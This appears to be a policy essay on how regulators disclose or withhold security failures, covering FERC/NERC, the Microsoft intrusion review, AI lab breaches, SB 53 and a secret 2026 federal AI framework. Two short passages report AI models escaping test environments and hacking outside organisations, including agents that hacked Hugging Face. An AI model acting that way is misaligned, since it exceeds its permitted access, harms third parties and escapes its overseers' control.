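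NERC filed its first cybersecurity notice in July 2010 and asked FERC to keep the utility's name secret. The public version described the violation and called the offender an "unidentified registered entity". Over the next nine years NERC made the same request in every cybersecurity notice but one, according to FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019), written jointly by FERC and NERC staff. The exception concerned the Southwestern Power Administration, which had disputed FERC's authority to fine it as a federal agency, so readers could not have understood the case without knowing its name.

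FERC's rules did not require this much secrecy. They generally keep a violation private until NERC files its notice, and afterwards only if it relates to a cybersecurity incident or if disclosure would endanger the grid. FERC argued in 2006 that just identifying a utility with a vulnerable system could help attackers choose a target, but it expected such cases to be limited. In practice, FERC withheld whatever NERC marked as sensitive until somebody asked for it. Nobody asked for a utility's name until 2018, so for eight years FERC's staff did not assess any of NERC's requests for secrecy.

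Then FERC received an unprecedented number of freedom-of-information requests. For each one, its staff considered whether the name, combined with details already public, would help someone plan an attack. They released a few names that they thought would not. As an example of a harmless case, they cite a violation of an old administrative rule about keeping detailed enough logs. LaFleur (2019), in *Statement of Commissioner LaFleur*, called the confidentiality of the notices a matter of growing controversy.

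In August 2019 the FERC and NERC staffs proposed to reverse the arrangement. A public cover letter would name the utility, the standard it had broken and the size of the penalty. A confidential attachment would describe the violation, the repairs and any potential weaknesses. NERC would file the notice only after the utility had finished its repairs, and could still ask FERC to withhold a name in unusual cases.

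The staffs argued that this would make the grid safer and enforcement more open. Under the old format, the details were already public, so anyone who learned the utility's name from a leak, or worked it out from a clue in the text, had both. A statement in a penalty decision FERC (2019) issued the same week welcomed the proposal for a similar reason. The staffs admitted that hackers might scan a named utility's systems more often or send its employees more phishing emails, but they thought a name and a penalty would not tell an attacker where the weak points were.

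Public Citizen (2019), a consumer advocacy group, had intervened in at least six FERC cybersecurity proceedings in eighteen months to demand the release of names. It applauded the proposal to publish them but thought the paper neglected other cybersecurity concerns. The U.S. Department of Energy generally supported the new format in its *Comments of the United States Department of Energy* (2019).

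Opponents focused on the admission about hackers. Hutchins, Tiao and Eames, three lawyers in private practice, argued that FERC was weighing openness against security when Congress had already firmly favored security in the 2015 FAST Act, which exempts sensitive information about electric infrastructure from freedom-of-information requests. They suggested that Congress might need to review the balance FERC had chosen.

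Naming carries some risk, as the lawyers argued, but the proposal would have named a utility only after it had repaired the fault, and hackers who want to attack a large utility can already find its name. The white paper gives no estimate of how many extra attacks naming would cause or how much it would improve compliance, so both sides were arguing largely from intuition.

The opponents prevailed in September 2020, when the two staffs issued a second white paper that dropped the public cover letter. NERC would ask FERC to treat each cybersecurity notice as entirely confidential. The public would lose the redacted notices it could read before the dispute, which described violations without naming the violators, and would not get the names that the 2019 format would have disclosed. The staffs cited the U.S. Department of Energy in support of secrecy, although it had generally backed the 2019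 format.

NERC kept its power to fine utilities, and a utility still has to pay even if the fine gets no publicity. But a penalty against one utility can no longer deter the others by embarrassing it. The campaign for openness also backfired, because the requests for names prompted the review that ended with less disclosure than before.

A regulator of AI labs could not easily copy the format that NERC used until 2020. One utility can be hidden among many, but a detailed description of a failure at one of five labs would probably identify the lab. The 2019 cover letter suits labs better because it reveals very little beyond the name and is published only after the repair. But if the regulator's evidence came from an intercept, the timing of the penalty could still alert the foreign intelligence service.

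### The Microsoft report

In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, publicly criticised a technology company by name over a foreign state's intrusion. President Biden had created the board in 2022 on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The review board's members came from government and industry. It could investigate and make recommendations, but it could not fine companies.

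The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained a signing key, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so. A second flaw let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open government and business accounts too.

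The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It noticed unusual activity on 15 June 2023 because it had paid for a premium licence with extra logs and had written its own alert to search them. It contacted Microsoft the next day. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It reached this verdict partly by interviewing other cloud companies and finding that they maintained security controls that Microsoft lacked. That comparison lets an audience tell a careless company from an unlucky one, and an outsider without the board's access could hardly have made it.

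The investigation also put pressure on Microsoft before the report came out. In September 2023, the company published a blog post explaining the likely cause of the intrusion. It admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly and just as the review was ending. The board asked its questions privately, but they probably had more force because the report was coming.

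Secrecy did not prevent any of this, even though the case centred on a foreign intelligence operation. US intelligence agencies cooperated fully, and the board could explain Microsoft's mistakes without naming all its sources. Many of the report's footnotes read "Anonymized". It helped that Microsoft and the State Department had their own evidence, and that Microsoft had announced the intrusion the previous July. If the only evidence had been an intercepted message from a Chinese officer, the board could not have written such a detailed report.

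It is harder to say whether the criticism improved Microsoft's security. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, a post by one of the board's members, Joyce (2024) described significant efforts by Microsoft to fix old weaknesses, including its Secure Future Initiative. But Microsoft had launched that programme before the report appeared, so the intrusion itself, or the prospect of a critical report, may have prompted it. The case was also a favourable one for shaming, because the victims were Microsoft's own customers, including the US government.

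The board lost its members before it could repeat the exercise on another company. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, saying this would eliminate "the misuse of resources" and prioritise national security. The board had recently begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had hacked nine US telecommunications companies. A dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the review was still at an early stage, and a former member expected any successors to have to start again.

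In May 2025, members of two U.S. Senate committees urged the department to restore the board. The department's deputy secretary had said the board would return "at the right time", according to Total Telecom. It had not returned by 20 November 2026, when Rosenzweig (2026) complained in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that nobody had independently reviewed the Salt Typhoon attacks. That week, members of both parties proposed a new board to review cyber and AI incidents, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

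The memo covered every advisory committee in the department, so it is not evidence that officials thought the Microsoft report had revealed too much. It does suggest that shaming can fail for a reason other than secrecy. A body that embarrasses powerful companies needs some protection from dismissal, and the board had very little.

### How two AI lab failures became known

No government body has published a comparable investigation of a spy's theft from an AI lab. Reporters revealed two of the best-documented security failures at labs.

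In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at a company meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion about fifteen months later, in July 2024, citing two people who spoke anonymously. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

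The executives' reasons for staying silent closely fit the worry about customers and victims. They decided against an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought national security was not at stake, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another state. They may have been right, but they reached that view without asking the FBI, which knows much more about foreign spies than a software company does.

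Some employees cared a great deal about security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing harm from future AI systems, wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He says the dismissal was politically motivated, while OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to it.

News of the second failure came out much faster. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release because of its hacking abilities. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story two weeks later, relying on documents and a person who feared reprisal. Bloomberg's reporters also saw screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE,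 2026).

The group's method was unsophisticated. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that access, and information about Anthropic's habits from an earlier breach at the AI training company Mercor, to guess where the model was. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the problem had spread to its core systems. The group could use the model, but the accounts do not suggest that it copied the weights.

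A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so. This is speculation, but it is understandable, because a foreign service that had used the same route would have had no reason to show a reporter.

The main obstacle to shaming in failures like these is a company's freedom to say nothing; classification kept neither of them secret. OpenAI could have announced its intrusion in April 2023 without revealing any government secret, and a law requiring labs to disclose serious intrusions could have made it do so. Labs do sometimes come forward. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) mentions Anthropic's 2026 disclosure that its own models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

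Two incidents cannot show what share of failures stays hidden, because the hidden ones are missing from the sample. These two were also likely to come out, because OpenAI had told its whole staff about one and the people who got into Mythos Preview had shared the secret in a forum. If the NSA discovers a theft through an intercept, only a few analysts and one cleared employee at the lab might know about it, and all of them could go to prison for talking to a reporter. Official secrecy may therefore cover only a small fraction of security failures at AI labs, but that fraction probably includes a large share of the thefts by foreign states.

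## Partial disclosure through delay, redaction, aggregation and anonymity

A regulator that cannot publish everything about a security failure can often publish part of it. It can delay publication, name the firm but redact the sensitive details, aggregate failures into totals for the whole industry, or describe one failure closely while keeping the firm anonymous.

Suppose again that a thief copies a lab's weights through a former contractor's account. The table shows what a regulator might publish under each form of partial disclosure.

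| Form | What the public reads | What survives of shaming | What the regulator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The full story, four months later | The audience knows whom to blame and why | Speed; other labs may leave the same kind of account open for four months |
| Redaction | The lab's name, and that it broke its security commitments | The lab's reputation suffers | The flaw stays hidden, so readers cannot judge how careless the lab was |
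| Aggregation | Two of the five labs had serious failures this year | Voters can judge whether the regime works | The lab itself pays nothing |
| Anonymity | One lab forgot to close a contractor's account, and a thief used it | Other labs know what to check | Nobody takes the blame |

### Delay in the securities rule

A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires publicly traded companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details whose disclosure would hamper the repair.

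The Attorney General can postpone the report by notifying the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30 if the risk continues. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond the total of 120 days requires an order from the SEC.

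Under the Justice Department's guidelines, a delay depends on whether disclosure would be dangerous, rather than whether the incident itself was. Protecting a confidential source is an accepted reason, so a listed company that learned of a theft from an NSA tear-line could qualify.

AT&T used the provision in 2024. It learned in April that hackers claimed to have copied its records of calls and texts, which turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and again on 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, twelve weeks after it first heard of the claim. AT&T was still blamed by name, but its customers spent those weeks not knowing that they should be on their guard.

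The rule's best feature is that the secrecy expires unless a senior official renews it. But 120 days may be too short for the NSA, because an intercept can stay useful for years, and would be far too long for another lab with the same weakness. The rule also leaves out privately held labs, and a company that decides a theft is not material doesn't have to report it.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

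Software researchers have used fixed delays for much longer. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which includes the embargoes on unpatched flaws described earlier, the finder gives the software's maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and makers, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days and, if the maker meets that deadline, waits another 30 for users to install the repair. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

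Project Zero reported in 2022 that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it had sent them under its deadline over the previous three years. Nobody knows how many they would have fixed without a deadline. Still, the figure suggests that firm deadlines seldom lead to the finder publishing an unrepaired flaw, which is what critics of deadlines fear.

In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it publishes the maker's name, the product and the date the deadline expires about a week after it reports a flaw. It publishes the technical details later. A maker that delays the repair must therefore do so in public, and attackers learn very little that would help them.

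This works because a repair makes the flaw nearly useless to attackers against anyone who installs it. After a theft of model weights, a lab can close the contractor's account, but the thief keeps the model, so there is no repair date after which publication becomes harmless.

The deadline also needs somebody to enforce it. An independent researcher who finds a flaw has the evidence and can publish it without the maker's agreement. When a spy steals weights, the evidence is usually held by the lab, which would rather say nothing, or by the NSA, which may be even less willing to disclose it. A regulator could partly solve this by setting an ordinary 90-day deadline for disclosing the flaw in the lab's defences and a separate one for disclosing the theft, which a named official would have to renew in writing, as under the securities rule.

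### SB 53 in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, combines redaction, aggregation and anonymity. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights. A developer may redact the framework to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

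Readers can therefore see which lab is withholding information, and roughly what it is. But the lab does its own redacting, so an executive embarrassed by a thin security plan can claim that disclosing it would create a cybersecurity risk, and nobody outside the lab has to approve the redaction beforehand. The five-year rule at least preserves the original for the state attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the Act.

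The public learns much less about incidents. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal research website, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives developers instructions for filing confidentially.

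From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. California's tracker page for the report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027 and lists nothing as filed, so it is too early to judge how much these reports will reveal.

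Even a detailed summary would probably leave out espionage. Under the Act as passed in 2025, a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and only studied it, nobody would be injured, at least at first, so the lab would have no duty to report the theft. The legislature could close this gap by changing the definition, because classification doesn't cause it.

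Incidents may also be missing from the state's summaries because the office may accept federal reporting rules in place of its own. The federal rules must be at least as strict, but they need not require labs to send anything to California. A lab that reported only to the federal government would then comply with the Act, but the state would have no report to review and summarise.

In July 2026, during SB 53's first year, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials found the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that by late August the company was asking the state to strengthen it.

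The California Attorney General's Office pursued OpenAI anyway, announcing a subpoena as part of a formal investigation (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the office sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The hack was public knowledge by then. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both kept quiet, SB 53 would not have required a report that could start an investigation.

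### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

At least once every three years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, tests each plant's defenses with a mock attack. A trained team carrying laser-fitted weapons tries to reach and "destroy" a target set, a group of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor's core.

Congress requires the NRC to report the results each year in a classified and an unclassified version. The public version mostly gives totals, such as how many exercises the NRC ran, how many faults its inspectors found, and how often the attackers destroyed a complete target set. It does not name the plants where the attackers succeeded. For individual plants, the NRC publishes a cover letter that discloses whether inspectors found a security problem but does not describe it.

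These totals are useful to voters and their representatives. If the attackers won one exercise in twenty last year and five in twenty this year, a senator has good reason to summon the NRC's chair. But a family living beside a plant can't tell from the totals whether that plant's guards lost, and the owner of a failing plant isn't publicly embarrassed, so the pressure to improve has to come from the NRC.

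Publishing only totals might not keep labs anonymous in an industry of five. If a regulator announced that two of the five had failed a mock break-in, customers would suspect all of them. The three that passed would want to say so, and everyone could then work out which two had failed. This process, which economists call unravelling, could have much of the same effect as naming the failing labs, but only if labs were free to talk about their results. If the regulator had promised the failing labs confidentiality to win their cooperation, it would in practice be breaking that promise.

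### Naming T-Mobile

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It often lets a deal proceed if the companies sign an agreement to protect sensitive data or systems, and it can fine them for breaking the agreement. Congress made companies' filings with the committee confidential. When the committee imposed its first fines, of $1 million in 2018 and $750,000 in 2019, it described the violations without naming the companies.

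In August 2024 the committee named a company it had fined, T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is the German company Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had signed an agreement in connection with its merger with Sprint. The committee announced that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and to report some of the incidents promptly. It concluded that this had harmed national security. The $60 million fine was by far the committee's largest penalty. An official told Reuters that publicity about such cases encourages other companies to comply.

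In the same update, however, the committee withheld the name of a company fined $8.5 million. The company's majority shareholders had removed all the independent directors, including the one responsible for security. Directors elsewhere can learn a lot from this anonymous case because it describes what to avoid. They learn less from the T-Mobile notice, which gives a name and a large penalty but very little about what went wrong.

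T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger, which it said had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, and said the data had never left the law enforcement community. That sounds much milder than harm to national security. Both descriptions could be accurate, and an outsider cannot tell how careless T-Mobile was. If a regulator named a lab in the same way, the lab could give a similar answer, and a regulator holding only classified evidence could not reply.

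### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 the American government and several labs tried partial disclosure on a secret far more valuable than one company's lapse. While testing their unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had independently found weaknesses in mathematics that protects internet traffic, and they told the government. The private talks had been going on since the summer, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, and Google had reported similar but more limited progress.

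On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director publicly disclosed, in a joint statement on the NSA website, that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify what the discoveries were or which systems they affected.

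On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the findings in their own statement. They ruled out any effect on the government's post-quantum standards. They also said they had consulted officials about what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

This is redaction, although the companies named here discovered the flaw and nobody is being shamed. The case therefore tests the narrower question of whether people can act on a warning that leaves out the flaw. To a fair extent they could. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, and Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up too. They could do this because the replacement methods already existed, and adopting them doesn't require knowing the flaw.

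The vagueness still did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even security experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods two days before the government's warning, and many people confused the two. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to clear up the confusion, and officials could have published most of its reassurances three days earlier without revealing any method.

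Full publication is possible when nobody depends on the broken system. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that affected no systems in use, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher.

### The request to stop looking

*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, cites two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had complied. The labs' joint statement does not mention a pause. The NSA was also considering rules that would let it see significant findings first and require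 security clearances for sensitive work.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, objects to this step. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to replace a vulnerable system, but distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have openly tried to break it and failed, and mathematical knowledge will spread beyond one country or a few labs. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

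Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nonetheless said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

The case for a pause depends largely on how far behind the nearest foreign rival is. If a Chinese lab would find the same weaknesses within weeks, a pause mostly delays defenders. If it is a year behind, its quickest way to catch up may be to steal the American work, and a pause leaves less to steal. VandeHei reports that such theft is one of the intelligence officials' fears. Neither side has published evidence on the size of the gap. The case for a pause is also stronger when the labs' own security is poor, but the public knows little about that security.

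### Can an adversary piece the secret together?

Intelligence agencies object to partial disclosure in general because a fact that looks harmless may complete a picture for someone who holds the other pieces. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and American law accepts it. The 2009 order on classification lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging that they do not reveal separately. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of universities that had hosted its secret research, because a knowledgeable reader could have used them to identify the researchers.

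But an agency can say this about almost any fact. David Pozen, a legal scholar, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005 that mosaic claims are very hard to disprove and that courts had become too willing to accept them. To disprove one, a judge would have to know what a foreign intelligence service already knows.

For anonymity, though, arithmetic supports the agencies. Suppose each detail in an anonymous report fits half of the firms it might describe. A reader would need about ten such details to single out one firm among a thousand, but only two or three to single out one of five labs. To protect a lab's identity, a regulator would have to remove nearly everything that made the report useful to the other labs. Totals can also reveal identities. If the NRC's yearly report showed a single serious failure, and only one plant's cover letter that year mentioned a problem, readers could match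 the failure to that plant.

Delay works much better, because a detail about a closed account or a replaced server does not help anyone break in, even when combined with many other details. After a delay, though, the timing may still point to an intercept.

The cryptography case offers a partial test. The two labs ruled out the post-quantum standards and explained that these rest on different mathematics, which pointed readers towards the older methods that the standards will replace. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The government had not approved those methods for its own use anyway, so their presence on the list proves little. A foreign mathematician could guess the general area from these disclosures, but it was already the obvious place to look, and they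 would still have no attack.

The fact that a search had succeeded at all was the more valuable clue, because a rival can now justify spending heavily on one. Officials could hardly have warned anyone without revealing this. They did not have to reveal how the labs might go further, and they did not do so in their public statements. A day after the labs' statement, VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

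## When the rules themselves are secret: the US frontier model framework of 2026

The secrets discussed so far are facts, such as who broke into a lab, through which flaw, and how the NSA found out. In 2026 the American government also began to keep secret some of its rules for dealing with AI labs. Secret rules damage responsive regulation more than secret facts do. A driver fined because of a hidden speed camera may doubt the camera but knows how to avoid another fine, while a driver fined on a road with no speed limit signs has to guess the limit.

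Every level of the enforcement pyramid depends on a known rule. An inspector who wants a factory to install a better fan has to explain how much vapour is too much, and a warning letter has to identify the breach. Tit-for-tat works only if both players can tell cooperation from cheating. A firm that doesn't know why the regulator is punishing it may decide the regulator has turned hostile, and stop cooperating. Shaming also requires the audience to know the rule, because customers can't blame a lab for missing a standard they have never seen.

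The effect of a secret rule therefore depends largely on who can read it. If every lab can read it but the public can't, officials can still persuade and warn labs in private, but they can't shame them publicly, and outsiders can't check what the officials do. If some labs can't read it either, officials can't even persuade those labs to follow it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order mostly concerns cybersecurity, but its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for frontier models.

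The benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what a model can do, covers "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials also set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

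Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure

Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. Press reports often describe them as running up to the public release.

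The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so if a model leaked from a federal office, the lab would have to sue under some other law or agreement.

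Nothing in the third section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. An article on the law and policy website Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority, and the order doesn't invoke any.

### A test of models, not of labs

Like the CAISI agreements, the order does not provide for inspecting a lab's own security. The benchmark measures how well a model can attack or defend computers, so a lab with poor security could complete the review without answering any questions about it. The NSA's partnerships on lab security come under a separate presidential memorandum.

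The review still affects the risk of theft. When the NSA designates a model, anyone who hears of the decision learns that the model is especially worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A spy who finds a lab too well defended could try the agency reviewing its model instead. The order's cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements are meant to prevent this, but outsiders can't judge whether they are adequate without reading the framework.

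### What leaked in August

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework had been finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see the details. The official replied that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

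The next day, officials went through the framework with company representatives at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Sources soon described parts of it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, meaning that the public can't download it. It has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework clearly defines neither of those terms.
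- The framework excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

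Axios did not specify whose employees would face limits. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean the lab's own staff. If so, this part of the framework would do the most to prevent theft, because employees without access to a model can't copy it. It would also significantly restrict labs that use unreleased models in their own work. But if a lab agreed to these terms and then left a covered model on an ordinary server, a journalist who found out could report that but couldn't tell readers whether the lab had broken its agreement.

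Even some people who had seen the framework were unsure how it would work. In *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) found that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance, while others thought this was because the framework was meant to change with the technology. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President Bush, thought nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

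### The threat behind a voluntary framework

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive. According to Protect Democracy's court memorandum, Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The bureau had never before used this authority to control access to a model. Mythos 5 returned first to trusted partners whose names the government did not disclose, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners.

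Critics therefore doubt that the framework is voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, similarly described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to Nolan. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that five Democratic senators had already asked the White House for its criteria. The article also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who describes a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

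Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion needed a threat behind it, but their theory also requires the firm to know what will trigger that threat. Secret rules can give officials more power than strict published ones, because a lab that can't tell which decisions might bring another ninety-minute directive has good reason to agree to whatever an official asks, even if the request has nothing to do with security.

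### Objections from smaller developers, left and right

Companies outside the meeting had a different complaint. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced models. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview also largely left out open-source developers. Small labs may not know whether their models are eligible, while large labs that have commented on a draft can plan their next releases around the review.

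Nolan found disagreement about whether leaving out open models helps or hurts the companies that make them. They face fewer obstacles, which may help them catch up. But customers may prefer closed models if they come to think of those as approved by the government, and an open developer can't easily prove that its own model would meet a standard it hasn't read. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. (Mitchell reports that officials were considering whether to bring open models in.)

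On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework, in a letter posted by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could enable regulatory capture. They also thought Congress needed it to write its own law.

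State legislators have a similar problem. California can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of SB 53's only if the federal rules are at least as strict, and it couldn't compare the two if the federal government put its rules in a secret framework.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the programme's legal authority, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the group also asked the agencies to release whatever they could separate from secret material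 and to list anything they withheld.

By the end of the month no agency had produced a record, and on 1 September Protect Democracy sued. Its *Complaint* (2026) expressly excludes the classified benchmark and thresholds and seeks only "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". The group asked the court for a fast decision because labs released new models every few weeks or months, and each might pass through the review before anyone outside could examine the rules.

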